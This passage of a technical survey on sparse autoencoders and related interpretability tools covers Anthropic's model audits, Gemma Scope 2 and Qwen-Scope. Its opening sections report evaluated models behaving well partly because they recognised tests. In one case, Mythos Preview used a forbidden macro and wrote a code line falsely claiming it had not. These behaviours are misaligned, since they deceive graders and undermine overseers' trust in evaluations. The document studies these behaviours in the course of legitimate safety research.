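Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) includes a study of misaligned behaviour that used a sparse dictionary. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that representations of "fake or suspicious content" and of AI safety grew stronger during training, and were active on emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail. *Tim Hua's Shortform* confirms that these representations were SAE latents. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed them, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. This suggests that part of its good behaviour in those tests depended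 on recognising that they were tests, which is hard to learn from the model's answers alone.

In another system card, Anthropic lists "feature activation monitoring" among its follow-up investigations of deception by omission, where a model left concerning information out of its answers. *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the assessment of Claude Mythos Preview (2026), describes an SAE trained on activations from about two thirds of the way through the model. Its latents included "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", and Anthropic used gradients to estimate which latents affected the model's behaviour.

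Models have continued to show signs of recognising tests. In the 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations largely distinguished evaluations from real use. Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour, but considered the trend worth watching closely.

### Natural language autoencoders

By 2026 Anthropic had developed an alternative to sparse dictionaries, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation in ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders*, which announced the method, explains that trained researchers still have to interpret the output of SAEs and attribution graphs. An NLA consists of two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the second, cut off at the layer being studied, tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Reinforcement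 learning rewards the first copy when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The rebuilt activations explained 60–80% of the variance in the originals.

Anthropic used NLAs to assess Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview before release. In one case, Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, and added a line to its code stating that it had used none. The NLA's descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, although the model had not written anything about doing so. For Opus 4.6, NLA descriptions indicated that the model recognised more than 5% of transcripts as tests in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten it never mentioned this. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the method, puts the share of transcripts recognised as tests at 26% for a standard coding benchmark.

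The NLA also did better than the SAE in the rerun of the auditing exercise, where agents with an NLA could identify the hidden objective without access to the training data. The comparison was not quite even, because the NLA, unlike the SAE, started as a copy of the audited model, which had already learned from the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then trained both tools on general text. Starting from a copy is still an advantage of the method, since a developer can copy any model it wants to audit. However, an NLA trained at a later layer did not reveal the objective.

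The main weakness of NLAs is that their descriptions contain false statements. For example, when Opus 4.6 read a passage about Korean history, the NLA named a historical source that the passage did not mention. General themes were more reliable than details, and so were statements that recurred over several tokens. SAEs are less prone to this kind of error because they apply a simple calculation to the activation, but people can still give their latents misleading names.

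NLAs also take far more computing power to run. Each description takes about 500 tokens of output, so the researchers considered it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. They thought SAEs or linear probes might be able to monitor a whole training run.

For these reasons, Anthropic has used NLAs alongside dictionaries. The researchers used SAE latents to check the NLA's descriptions and found strong agreement overall. They also used both methods to study a case where Opus 4.6 ignored the output of a calculation tool. They had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that a latent for numbers ending in 91 was already active on the original problem. OpenAI was still using its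 GPT-4o dictionary in December 2025, months after Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given SAE research a lower priority.

None of these tools has yet proved better than careful reading at predicting what causes a model's behaviour. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours from two models and tested their causes by editing the prompts and sampling new answers. One model, for example, made a coding error because of misleading parameter names. An agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some agents saw only the transcript, while others could also query an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). None of the tools improved the predictions. Their output usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and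 the behaviour, but almost never stated that the first had caused the second.

The behaviours in this test were simpler than most of those in system cards, and more complicated behaviours, such as deceiving a grader, may leave clearer traces in the activations. But Karvonen and colleagues, who include Anthropic staff, concluded that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive evidence. They also noted that most case studies in system cards do not compare their findings with what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone. Without that comparison, it is generally impossible to know how much the latents added.

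## Gemma Scope 2, 2025: dictionaries for Gemma 3 and its chat models

Anthropic and OpenAI ran those investigations on models whose weights they keep private. On 19 December 2025, Google DeepMind let outsiders try similar work by releasing dictionaries for all five sizes of Gemma 3, an open-weight family with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In its announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the company called this the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab that it knew of.

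### Why the team built it

The same team had given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority earlier that year, after its dictionaries performed worse than linear probes. It acknowledged this in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* and added, "we still hope these will serve as a useful tool for the community".

Smith and colleagues had become pessimistic about dictionaries ever capturing a model's true concepts, and were unsure that such concepts exist. But they thought an imperfect description might be enough to debug puzzling behaviour or investigate whether a model is deceptive, and they wanted to keep dictionaries available for such work.

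In the *Gemma Scope 2* technical paper, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) say they would like to see large-scale circuit analysis and the debugging of strange behaviour, and are "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures". They wanted dictionaries for a more advanced model family than Gemma 2 so that researchers could study more complex and potentially harmful behaviour.

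### What the release contains

The first suite covered every layer of two models and only three layers of the 27B one. The second covers every layer of all five sizes, in both the base and the instruction-tuned version. Four layers of each model, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth, have a wider choice:

| Type | Models | Layers | Widths | Target L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | All | Every layer | 16,384 and 262,144 | 10 and 100 |
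| SAE | All | Four depths | 16,384 to 1,048,576 | 10, 50 and 150 |
| Transcoder | All | Every layer | 16,384 and 262,144 | 10 and 100 |
| Transcoder | All | Four depths | 16,384 to 262,144 | 10, 50 and 150 |
| Crosscoder | All | Four depths together | 65,536 to 1,048,576 | 50 and 150 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 270M and 1B | All layers together | 262,144 and 524,288 | 50 and 150 |

The SAEs cover the same three sites as before (attention output, MLP output and residual stream), though only the residual stream has dictionaries with a million latents. Each layer of each model version has at least 20 dictionaries, which makes about 7,500 in total, not counting the extra ones at the four depths. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data to train the dictionaries, roughly five times as much as for the first suite, and they have over a trillion parameters in total.

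For finding latents linked to a behaviour, the team recommends residual-stream dictionaries at the four depths, with 262,144 latents and an L0 of 30 to 60. For circuit analysis it recommends transcoders, and suggests the narrower ones for large models because tracing circuits takes a lot of computation.

### Matryoshka training and feature absorption

The most important change to training addresses feature absorption, in which a narrow latent fires in place of a broader one on some of the inputs where the broader one should fire. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) showed why the sparsity penalty causes it.

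Suppose a model adds one direction, s, to its activation for every word that starts with S, and another, h, for the word "short". The directions are perpendicular and have length 1, so the activation for "short" is s + h. A dictionary with one latent for each direction reconstructs this perfectly with two active latents, for a penalty of 2λ. A single latent with the direction s + h reconstructs it equally well for a penalty of λ, but the "starts with S" latent then has to stay off for "short", because activating it would add s twice. Training favors this second dictionary because its penalty is lower, even though its "starts with S" latent misses a word that starts with S.

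Chanin and colleagues found this case in a first-suite dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent activated on words starting with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction contained about a fifth as much of the S direction as the first latent's did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. When the researchers removed the S component from the "short" latent's direction, that latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, and changing the width or sparsity did not solve it. This is a serious problem for monitoring, since a latent that seems to detect deception could miss some kinds of deception for no visible reason.

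Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls, orders the latents and requires the first few thousand to reconstruct the activation by themselves. The first group plus the next must do so too, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The training loss adds up the errors:

L = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

where x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction from the i-th nested group, or prefix. Suppose that the "starts with S" latent is in the first prefix and the "short" latent is only in the full dictionary. For the word "short", the two solutions then compare as follows:

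| Solution | Error of the prefix | Error of the full dictionary | Sparsity penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both latents active | 1 | 0 | 2λ | 1 + 2λ |
| "Short" absorbs "starts with S" | 2 | 0 | λ | 2 + λ |

Absorption now increases the loss more whenever λ is below 1, because the prefix can't use the "short" latent and has to represent the S direction itself.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* tested Matryoshka dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with five prefixes from 2,048 to 65,536 latents. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK dictionary of the same size. The Matryoshka dictionary needed an average of one latent for each first letter, compared with three for BatchTopK. It explained slightly less of the variance (70% against 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

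Google DeepMind says in its announcement that Matryoshka training "resolves certain flaws discovered in Gemma Scope". McDougall and colleagues are more cautious, and list whether it resolves feature splitting as an open question. They do not report absorption scores for Gemma 3. In their only test of the Matryoshka loss, earlier latents activated more often than later ones, as expected if the earlier latents represent broader concepts. The evidence that the loss reduces absorption therefore comes from Gemma 2. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that SAEs trained this way still have some faults, including redundant latents.

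### Penalties on the number and frequency of active latents

For the first suite, the team set a penalty λ for each active latent and found out after training what L0 this produced. Gemma Scope 2 aims for a chosen L0, written L*, by penalising deviations in either direction:

penalty = λ × (2 / L*) × (L0 − L*)²

With a target L0 of 50, an L0 of 40 or 60 gives a penalty of 4λ. An L0 of 100 gives 100λ, the same as under the old rule. Dictionaries trained this way have similar sparsity, which makes them easier to compare across layers and model sizes.

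A second penalty targets latents that are active on a large share of tokens and are often hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues traced them to the L0 penalty, which depends only on the average frequency, so one latent active on half of all tokens incurs the same penalty as ten latents active on 5% each. They added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency, which penalizes the single latent much more than the ten. On the 9B chat model, this removed most of the high-frequency latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse.

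Smith and colleagues were unsure that this was an improvement. Some high-frequency latents might represent something real that nobody can interpret yet, and the penalty might split them into rarer latents that are equally hard to interpret. They had not tested the effect on steering or probing. Gemma Scope 2 uses an aggressive version of the penalty.

### Dictionaries fine-tuned on real conversations

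The few chat dictionaries in the first Gemma Scope suite were trained on web documents wrapped in chat markers. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and had each instruction-tuned Gemma model write the responses. They then fine-tuned the base model's dictionaries on these conversations.

Smith and colleagues had compared this approach with training chat dictionaries from scratch and found no significant difference on their harmful-intent probes, so they recommended fine-tuning because it was easier. They also tried randomly resetting some latents before fine-tuning, in case the existing ones were too fixed to learn chat-specific features. This didn't improve the probes and made the latents somewhat less interpretable.

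Fine-tuning also lets researchers compare a chat dictionary directly with the base dictionary it came from, but it may limit what the chat dictionary can learn. Goodfire had found that latents from dictionaries trained only on chat were better for steering than those trained on web text, and the DeepMind team did not report a steering comparison.

### Short end-to-end fine-tuning

Ordinary training penalizes reconstruction errors of the same size equally, even though some affect the model's predictions much more than others. End-to-end training adds the effect on predictions to the loss, which requires running the language model at every training step. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, estimated that collecting activations this way could take up to 48 times as much compute when training six SAEs on a middle layer.

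Karvonen trained normally and used the combined loss only for the last 25 million tokens, between 0.5% and 10% of a typical run. This closed 20–50% of the gap between the model's normal loss and its substituted loss, about as much as full end-to-end training. At the sparsest setting, with 20 active latents, it did worse than full end-to-end training.

McDougall and colleagues applied a version of this to a selected few of their dictionaries, with the loss

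(MSE + αβ × KL) / (1 + β)

where MSE is the reconstruction error, KL measures how far the model's predictions move when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and β sets how much the predictions matter. The factor α is MSE divided by KL, recomputed at each step and treated as a constant. If MSE is 100 and KL is 0.5, then α is 200, and both terms count as 100. With β = 1 the total is also 100, so the loss keeps its scale and the sparsity penalty needs no retuning.

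The benefit may be limited to fidelity. On SAEBench, Karvonen's fine-tuned ReLU dictionaries did better on single-latent probes and at changing one fact without disturbing others, but notably worse at removing a misleading cue such as gender. Karvonen thought the method was most useful for circuit analysis, where smaller errors leave fewer gaps in the graph.

### Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

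Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) proposed the crosscoder in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. A crosscoder uses a single dictionary for several sets of activations, which can come from different layers of one model or from two versions of a model. Like a cross-layer transcoder, it avoids giving the same concept a separate latent in every layer.

The crosscoders in Gemma Scope 2 cover the residual stream at the four chosen depths. They are "weakly causal", which means that each latent reads one of these layers and helps reconstruct only that layer and the later ones. A latent that reads the layer at 50% depth, for example, helps reconstruct the layers at 50%, 65% and 85%. Cross-layer transcoders follow the same rule but reconstruct MLP outputs.

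In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that when a crosscoder compares two models, the latents exclusive to one model tended to be active often and to respond to several unrelated things. This makes it harder to use such crosscoders to find what fine-tuning changed. McDougall and colleagues trained their crosscoders only across layers of the same model.

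The Gemma Scope 2 team trained cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B models, probably because the compute and memory needed rise so steeply with depth. A cross-layer transcoder has one set of decoder directions for each pair of reading and writing layers, so the 1B model's 26 layers need 351 sets and the 12B model's 48 layers need 1,176. Each direction vector is also about three times as long in the 12B model. The team avoided much of the computation by skipping inactive latents but still had to split the decoder weights across many chips.

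To save training time, the team built its multi-layer dictionaries from finished single-layer ones. Joining these directly gave many latents for the same concept at different layers, so the team went through the layers in order and, for each latent it picked, excluded the most similar ones in later layers. It then gradually lowered the target L0 over 50,000 training steps. In the crosscoder the team examined, the directions stayed fairly close to their starting values, which suggests that the single-layer latents were a good starting point.

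### The paper's evaluations

McDougall and colleagues wrote that there was still no consensus on how to measure a dictionary's quality, and they used mostly the same tests as for the first suite:

- **Fidelity:** as on Gemma 2, residual-stream dictionaries raised the model's loss more than attention or MLP ones.
- **Frequency:** over 50,000 sequences, no residual-stream latent was active on more than 10% of tokens.
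- **Interpretability:** in an automated test on the 1B base model, latents that activated more often scored slightly lower. Greater width and higher L0 improved reconstruction without much effect on these scores.
- **Transcoders:** adding a skip connection, a learned linear map from the MLP's input to its output, lowered the reconstruction error at a given sparsity.

The frequency result shows that the penalty worked as intended, but not that the remaining latents are better. In a graph for the prompt "The National Data Authority (N", cross-layer transcoders also needed fewer latents than single-layer ones to account for the same influence on the output. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding, though a single prompt is weak evidence.

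The paper has no tests of steering or probing, and no interpretability control using a model with random weights. Its list of open problems includes finding tasks on which dictionaries can compete with simple baselines, as it did in 2024.

### Uses and criticisms in 2026

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses the release's full coverage to examine whether latents' descriptions hold across languages, scripts and rewordings at every layer of the 27B model, which the first suite would not have allowed. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) publicly demonstrates safety-related latents in the 27B chat model. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise* (2026) uses the 4B and 12B chat models to study how the multiple-choice format affects medical answers, and reports a reconstruction error of about 14% for its 16,384-latent dictionaries.

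But studying larger models still takes a lot of compute, even with free dictionaries. For this reason, *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), an audit of the latents behind wrong multiple-choice answers, goes no further than the 4B model.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, used the dictionaries to look for changes that are hard to see in raw activations. Chopra fine-tuned the 1B chat model separately on four tasks and compared its activations before and after. After training on 2,000 logical-reasoning examples, the raw activations at layer 22 had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the originals, but the latent activations had a similarity of 0.557. Chopra concluded that fine-tuning changes much more than the raw similarity suggests.

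This interpretation needs a control, because latents near their thresholds can switch on or off after a small shift in any direction, and a cosine of 0.96 is an angle of about 16 degrees, which is not tiny. Adding random noise of the same size to the activations would show how much of the drop comes from fine-tuning and how much from the encoder's sensitivity.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes guaranteed bounds on how unfaithful a dictionary is to the model, and finds that the gap widens with depth over all 26 layers of the 1B model. The bounds are loose, however, because the method handles JumpReLU's jump at the threshold poorly.

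Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested whether the set of active latents describes the input. If each active latent stands for a concept, adding a compatible concept should add latents without removing others, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. They added up to five adjectives to each of 200 nouns, in sentences such as "This is a yellow shovel", and found that latents active on the noun alone became inactive as the descriptions got longer. Dictionaries trained on artificial data could pass the same kind of test.

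The sets of active latents also matched human categories, such as birds, no better than the raw activations did, and hardly reflected which members people consider typical. The poor match with typicality may be due more to Gemma than to the dictionaries, since raw activations in language models also match typicality poorly. Most of the main results come from the 270M model and a dictionary of 16,384 latents, so larger models or dictionaries might do better. But the vanishing noun latents closely resemble the holes that Matryoshka training was meant to prevent, and they make it risky to conclude that a concept is absent because its latent is inactive.

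## Qwen-Scope, 2026: dictionaries as tools for model development

When Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, it was still looking for tasks on which dictionaries could compete with simple baselines. In May 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team published its own open dictionaries, along with six uses for them in ordinary language model development. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers mostly use latents to describe finished models, and that developers could also use them to control, evaluate and train models. Alibaba Cloud's announcement also describes the suite as a way to both understand and optimise models.

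### Seven models and all their layers

The suite covers seven models from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. Two are mixture-of-experts models, which split each layer's feed-forward block into many parallel "experts". A router picks a few experts for each token, so the model uses only part of its weights at a time.

| Model | Layers | Width | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 28 | 32,768 | 50 and 100 |
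| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 65,536 | 50 and 100 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 24 | 32,768 | 50 and 100 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 65,536 | 50 and 100 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, instruction-tuned | 64 | 81,920 | 50 and 100 |
| Qwen3 30B, mixture of experts | 48 | 32,768 or 131,072 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5 35B, mixture of experts | 40 | 32,768 or 131,072 | 50 or 100 |

Each group of dictionaries covers one combination of model, width and k, with one dictionary per layer. The 14 groups contain 544 dictionaries and about 37 million latents in total. All of the dictionaries decompose the residual stream, and all were trained on base models except those for the 27B model.

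The dictionaries are 16 times as wide as the activation vector, except for the wider mixture-of-experts dictionaries, which the team made 64 times as wide to capture finer distinctions. These also have a k of 100, while the narrow ones have a k of 50, so a user who finds a difference between the wide and narrow dictionaries can't tell whether width or sparsity caused it.

The training recipe is close to OpenAI's, with TopK and the auxiliary loss for dead latents. The team reports that almost none of the dictionaries have a significant number of dead latents. It trained them on Alibaba's in-house pretraining data, so nobody outside the company can repeat the training.

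### Outlier tokens and reconstruction error

Some tokens in Qwen3 1.7B and 8B, usually the first of a text, have activation vectors many times longer than those of other tokens. The team removed these vectors from the dictionaries' training data because they destabilised training, but did not give the cut-off. *Qwen-Scope* also gives no figures for variance explained or substituted loss, so users had to measure the dictionaries' fidelity themselves.

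Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for three layers of Qwen3 8B, with and without the 0.8% of tokens whose vectors were more than five times the median length. These are the shares of variance that the dictionaries with k = 100 leave unexplained:

| Layer | All tokens | Without the outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 110% | 21% |
| 18 | 15% | 28% |
| 30 | 6% | 24% |

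When outlier tokens are included, the layer 7 dictionary does worse than always guessing the average activation, because it never saw such long vectors in training. At layer 30 the outliers raise the score instead. They account for most of the variance, nearly all of it along one direction, and the dictionary reconstructs that direction well enough to score 94% overall, even though it misses about a quarter of the variance on ordinary tokens. The figures for ordinary tokens are the ones that matter for interpretation, and with k = 50 the dictionaries miss 24% to 33% of the variance there. Anyone who runs these dictionaries over whole texts needs to exclude the outlier tokens first.

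### Six uses and their baselines

The team's six applications differ a lot in how hard it tested them:

| Use | Main result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Two examples | Nothing |
| Measuring benchmark redundancy | Rank correlation of 0.85 with a measure based on model scores | No simpler estimate |
| Detecting toxic text | F1 score above 0.90 in English | No other classifier |
| Writing safety training data | 77.75% accuracy | Other synthetic data, 72% |
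| Fine-tuning against language mixing | 26–100% less mixing | A penalty on tokens, and reinforcement learning |
| Reinforcement learning against repetition | Much less endless repetition | Ordinary reinforcement learning |

Qwen-Scope gives two examples of steering. In the first, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt with some Chinese mixed in. The team ranked the latents active on the answer and found a strongly active one for Chinese text. Suppressing it during generation removed the Chinese and kept the English answer. In the second, turning up a latent for classical Chinese made the model continue a modern story in a classical style.

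Two chosen examples don't show how often such a fix works, and the team did not compare it with an instruction to answer only in English. Prompting would be hard to beat. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make models follow simple rules, such as writing in lower case or without commas. On Qwen3 8B, prompting succeeded 95.6% of the time, and the best of five activation steering methods succeeded 39.3% of the time. They tested steering with latents only on Gemma 2 9B, where it succeeded 19.2% of the time, compared with 89.9% for prompting.

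**Benchmark redundancy.** Developers test each new version of a model on many benchmarks, and much of that effort may be wasted if the questions are similar. The team first measured this redundancy directly by running 26 checkpoints (models saved at different stages of training and trained on different data mixtures) on 17 benchmarks. They counted a benchmark as redundant if small random subsets of its questions ranked the checkpoints in the same order as the full set.

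The team then tried to estimate redundancy without running the checkpoints, from the latents active on the last token of each question:

redundancy = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / F

Here N is the number of questions, F is the number of distinct latents that the benchmark activates, and c_n is the average share of those latents that n random questions activate. Suppose three questions activate latents {a, b}, {a, b} and {a, c}. Then F is 3, the values of c_1, c_2 and c_3 are 0.67, 0.89 and 1, and the redundancy is 0.85. If each question had activated two latents that no other question activated, F would be 6, the values would be 0.33, 0.67 and 1, and the redundancy would be 0.33.

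Across the 17 benchmarks, the estimate had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the direct measure. Some of this correlation may reflect benchmark size, because both measures tend to rise with the number of questions. A large benchmark needs a smaller fraction of its questions to settle a ranking and also runs out of new latents sooner. The team points to exceptions, such as SuperGPQA, which has 26,529 questions and fairly low redundancy. But it did not report how well the number of questions alone, or a simple comparison of their wording, predicts redundancy.

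The team uses the same method to compare benchmarks. MATH, a set of competition problems, activates 63% of the latents that the school-level GSM8K activates, while GSM8K activates only 10% of MATH's. The team concludes that a developer who uses MATH can safely drop GSM8K. That goes further than the evidence, because MATH doesn't activate the other 37% of GSM8K's latents, and a benchmark that activates more latents will cover more of any other benchmark's latents by chance. Across 28 pairs of benchmarks, overlap in latents had a correlation of 0.68 with similarity in the checkpoints' scores, and 0.76 after the team corrected for general ability. A developer could use the overlap to choose which benchmarks to examine, but would still want to check the rankings before dropping one.

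Qwen-Scope used latents to classify toxic text in 13 languages, with 4,000 labelled examples per language for choosing latents and 1,000 for testing. It scored each latent by the share of toxic examples in which the latent is active anywhere in the text, minus the same share for clean examples. It kept up to ten of the highest-scoring latents in a layer and classified a new text as toxic if any of them was active. The classifier needs no further training, and a person can trace every decision to a latent and a token.

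On English text, this rule reached an F1 score above 0.90 with both Qwen3 1.7B and 8B. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that the rule flags. Flagging every text would score 0.67, because half of the examples are toxic. Latents chosen on English also worked well in Russian and French, much less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. Transfer was better in the 8B model.

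The team argues for using latents instead of training a classifier on the grounds that they need few labels. Latents chosen with a tenth of the examples performed about 99% as well as latents chosen with all of them. But the team didn't compare them with a linear probe, which might need equally few labels, or with a word list, which would be a useful baseline because toxic text contains many telltale words. In the two earlier studies on Gemma 2 that included linear probes, the probes generally did better than latents, including at detecting harmful requests.

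**Safety data.** Developers train models to refuse harmful requests by showing them examples, which tend to miss unusual kinds of harm. The team used latents from layer 30 of Qwen3 8B to look for what was missing:

1. A language model judged from each latent's description whether the latent was relevant to safety.
2. The team ran an existing set of safety examples through the model and listed the relevant latents that none of them activated.
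3. For each missing latent, a language model wrote a direct request from the description, then versions disguised as jailbreaks, and a suitable answer.
4. The team kept only requests that activated the intended latent.

The resulting data activated 99.74% of the target latents, far more than the same amount of ordinary or randomly generated safety data. This is nearly guaranteed, because the last step discards every example that misses its target. What matters is how the model behaves after training. The team fine-tuned it on 50,000 general examples plus different mixtures of safety data:

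| Safety data added | Harmful requests that succeed | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 3.5% | 61.75% |
| 8,000 real examples | 22% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 random synthetic | 20% | 36% | 72% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 written for missing latents | 24% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 real examples | 21% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

Accuracy here is the average of two rates, the share of harmful requests blocked and the share of harmless requests answered. The random synthetic data are a fair control because they use the same budget and differ mainly in how the team chose the topics. Using the latents improved accuracy by almost 6 points over that control and nearly matched the accuracy achieved with a data set 15 times as large.

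The whole gain comes from the model refusing fewer harmless requests. It blocked slightly fewer harmful requests than it did with random data, whereas one would expect it to block more if the new examples had taught it to recognise kinds of harm it had missed. The method could still be valuable, since excessive refusal is a real problem, but it may have helped because the new harmless examples lie closer to the boundary between harmless and harmful requests. The results are also noisy enough to call for repeated runs. Accuracy with 40,000 real examples was 70.25%, lower than with 8,000.

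### A fine-tuning loss against language mixing

Steering has to run every time the model is used, so the team also looked for ways to build the correction into the weights. It drew on earlier work at Alibaba, *SASFT* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025). *SASFT* identified language latents by comparing each latent's average activation on one language with its average on other languages. The Chinese latent's pre-activation rose over the tokens before a model slipped into Chinese, and subtracting the latent's direction just before the slip made such slips less common. Subtracting an English latent's direction had little effect.

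They then added a term to the ordinary fine-tuning loss:

extra loss = λ × Σ max(0, f_s − α)

Here f_s is the pre-activation of a latent for the unwanted language, and α is that latent's usual pre-activation on text in the language at hand. The sum is over the chosen latents and is averaged over tokens in other languages. If the Chinese latent's usual value on English text is −2, an English token with a value of −0.5 adds 1.5λ, so the loss can act before the latent becomes active. Setting α to zero worked less well in most cases.

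The comparison with other methods is the most thorough of the six. One baseline lowers the probability of tokens in the unwanted language during fine-tuning. Another follows ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewards answers in the right language. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained the unwanted language, after fine-tuning on 210,000 examples:

| Method | 1.7B, Chinese | 1.7B, Russian | 1.7B, Korean | 8B, Chinese | 8B, Russian | 8B, Korean |
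|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| With reinforcement learning | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| With a token penalty | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| With the latent loss | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The latent loss was clearly best on the 1.7B model, but on the 8B model it barely beat the alternatives on Chinese, the most common problem. With a smaller training set, reinforcement learning did marginally better on Russian (0.06% against 0.07%), so the Qwen team's claim that the latent loss consistently outperforms all baselines is slightly too strong. Effects on other abilities were mixed. After training against Chinese on the smaller set, the 8B model gained 2.4 points on a coding benchmark and lost 2.9 on a common-sense benchmark.

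Deng and colleagues also tested Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, using the dictionaries from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, and cut language mixing by more than half in 23 of 30 settings overall. This is good evidence that the loss works, but weaker evidence that it needs a dictionary, because it uses the dictionary only for a few directions that separate one language from the others. Subtracting the average activation on other text from the average on Chinese text would also give such a direction, but the comparison does not include this method.

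### Repetition as a negative example

Models occasionally repeat the same text until they reach their length limit. Ordinary reinforcement learning has the model write several answers to a prompt, scores them, and makes the better ones more likely. It does little to prevent the repetition because the repetition rarely appears in those answers.

The Qwen team first tried using steering to produce better answers for the model to learn from. This failed because turning up a latent can't supply the correct steps in a hard problem and may make the text less fluent. The team then used steering to produce bad answers, where clumsy text does no harm. *Qwen-Scope* is unusual in reporting the failed attempt.

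To find the latents for repetition, the researchers compared each latent's activation on the first and last occurrence of the same token in a runaway answer. Turning these latents up made normal answers repeat themselves, and turning them down reduced repetition in answers prone to it. But the latents were also active when repetition was appropriate, such as when repeating the options of a multiple-choice question. A loss that suppressed them, like the one against language mixing, might therefore have damaged the model's ability to repeat text when it should.

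So in each group of answers, the team steered one toward repetition so that the scoring would penalise it. On about 10,000 held-out prompts, repetition fell quickly to a very low level in Qwen3 1.7B, 8B and the 30B mixture-of-experts model, while ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it only modestly. Scores on a multilingual mathematics benchmark rose 2 to 6 points above the models' starting scores, but instruction-following scores fell by 1 to 2 points.

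The comparison shows that adding repetitive answers helps, but not that steering a latent is needed to produce them. The team did not try the much simpler method of copying a passage from a normal answer many times. Steering may produce more realistic failures, since the model itself writes them, but that has not been tested.

### Other researchers' use of the dictionaries

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) takes the last-layer dictionary that the Qwen team trained on the base version of Qwen3 1.7B and applies it to the instruction-tuned version.

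*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports that the dictionary's reconstructions explained only about half of the variance over 549 questions, but intervening on the selected latents still changed the outcome in all 30 cases of its causal test. An earlier check had given 82% of the variance because it used activations from a different layer than the one the dictionary was trained on.

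*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise* reports a reconstruction error of about 34% for Qwen-Scope at layer 31 of Qwen3 8B, the best of four layers in a pilot. That is more than double the error of the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries in the same paper, which have a quarter as many latents, though the outlier tokens that distort such figures may differ between the two models. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses Qwen-Scope, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope to study whether models' written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers.

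By June 2026, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) had described an alternative for chat models, a set of dictionaries for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. These were trained on the public FineWeb-Edu collection so that others can reproduce them, and they also cover the attention and MLP outputs, which Qwen-Scope leaves out. Neuronpedia hosts Qwen-Scope's dictionaries for the 27B model, but visitors can only browse the latents and can't yet run their own text through the model.

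### Dictionaries for mixture-of-experts models

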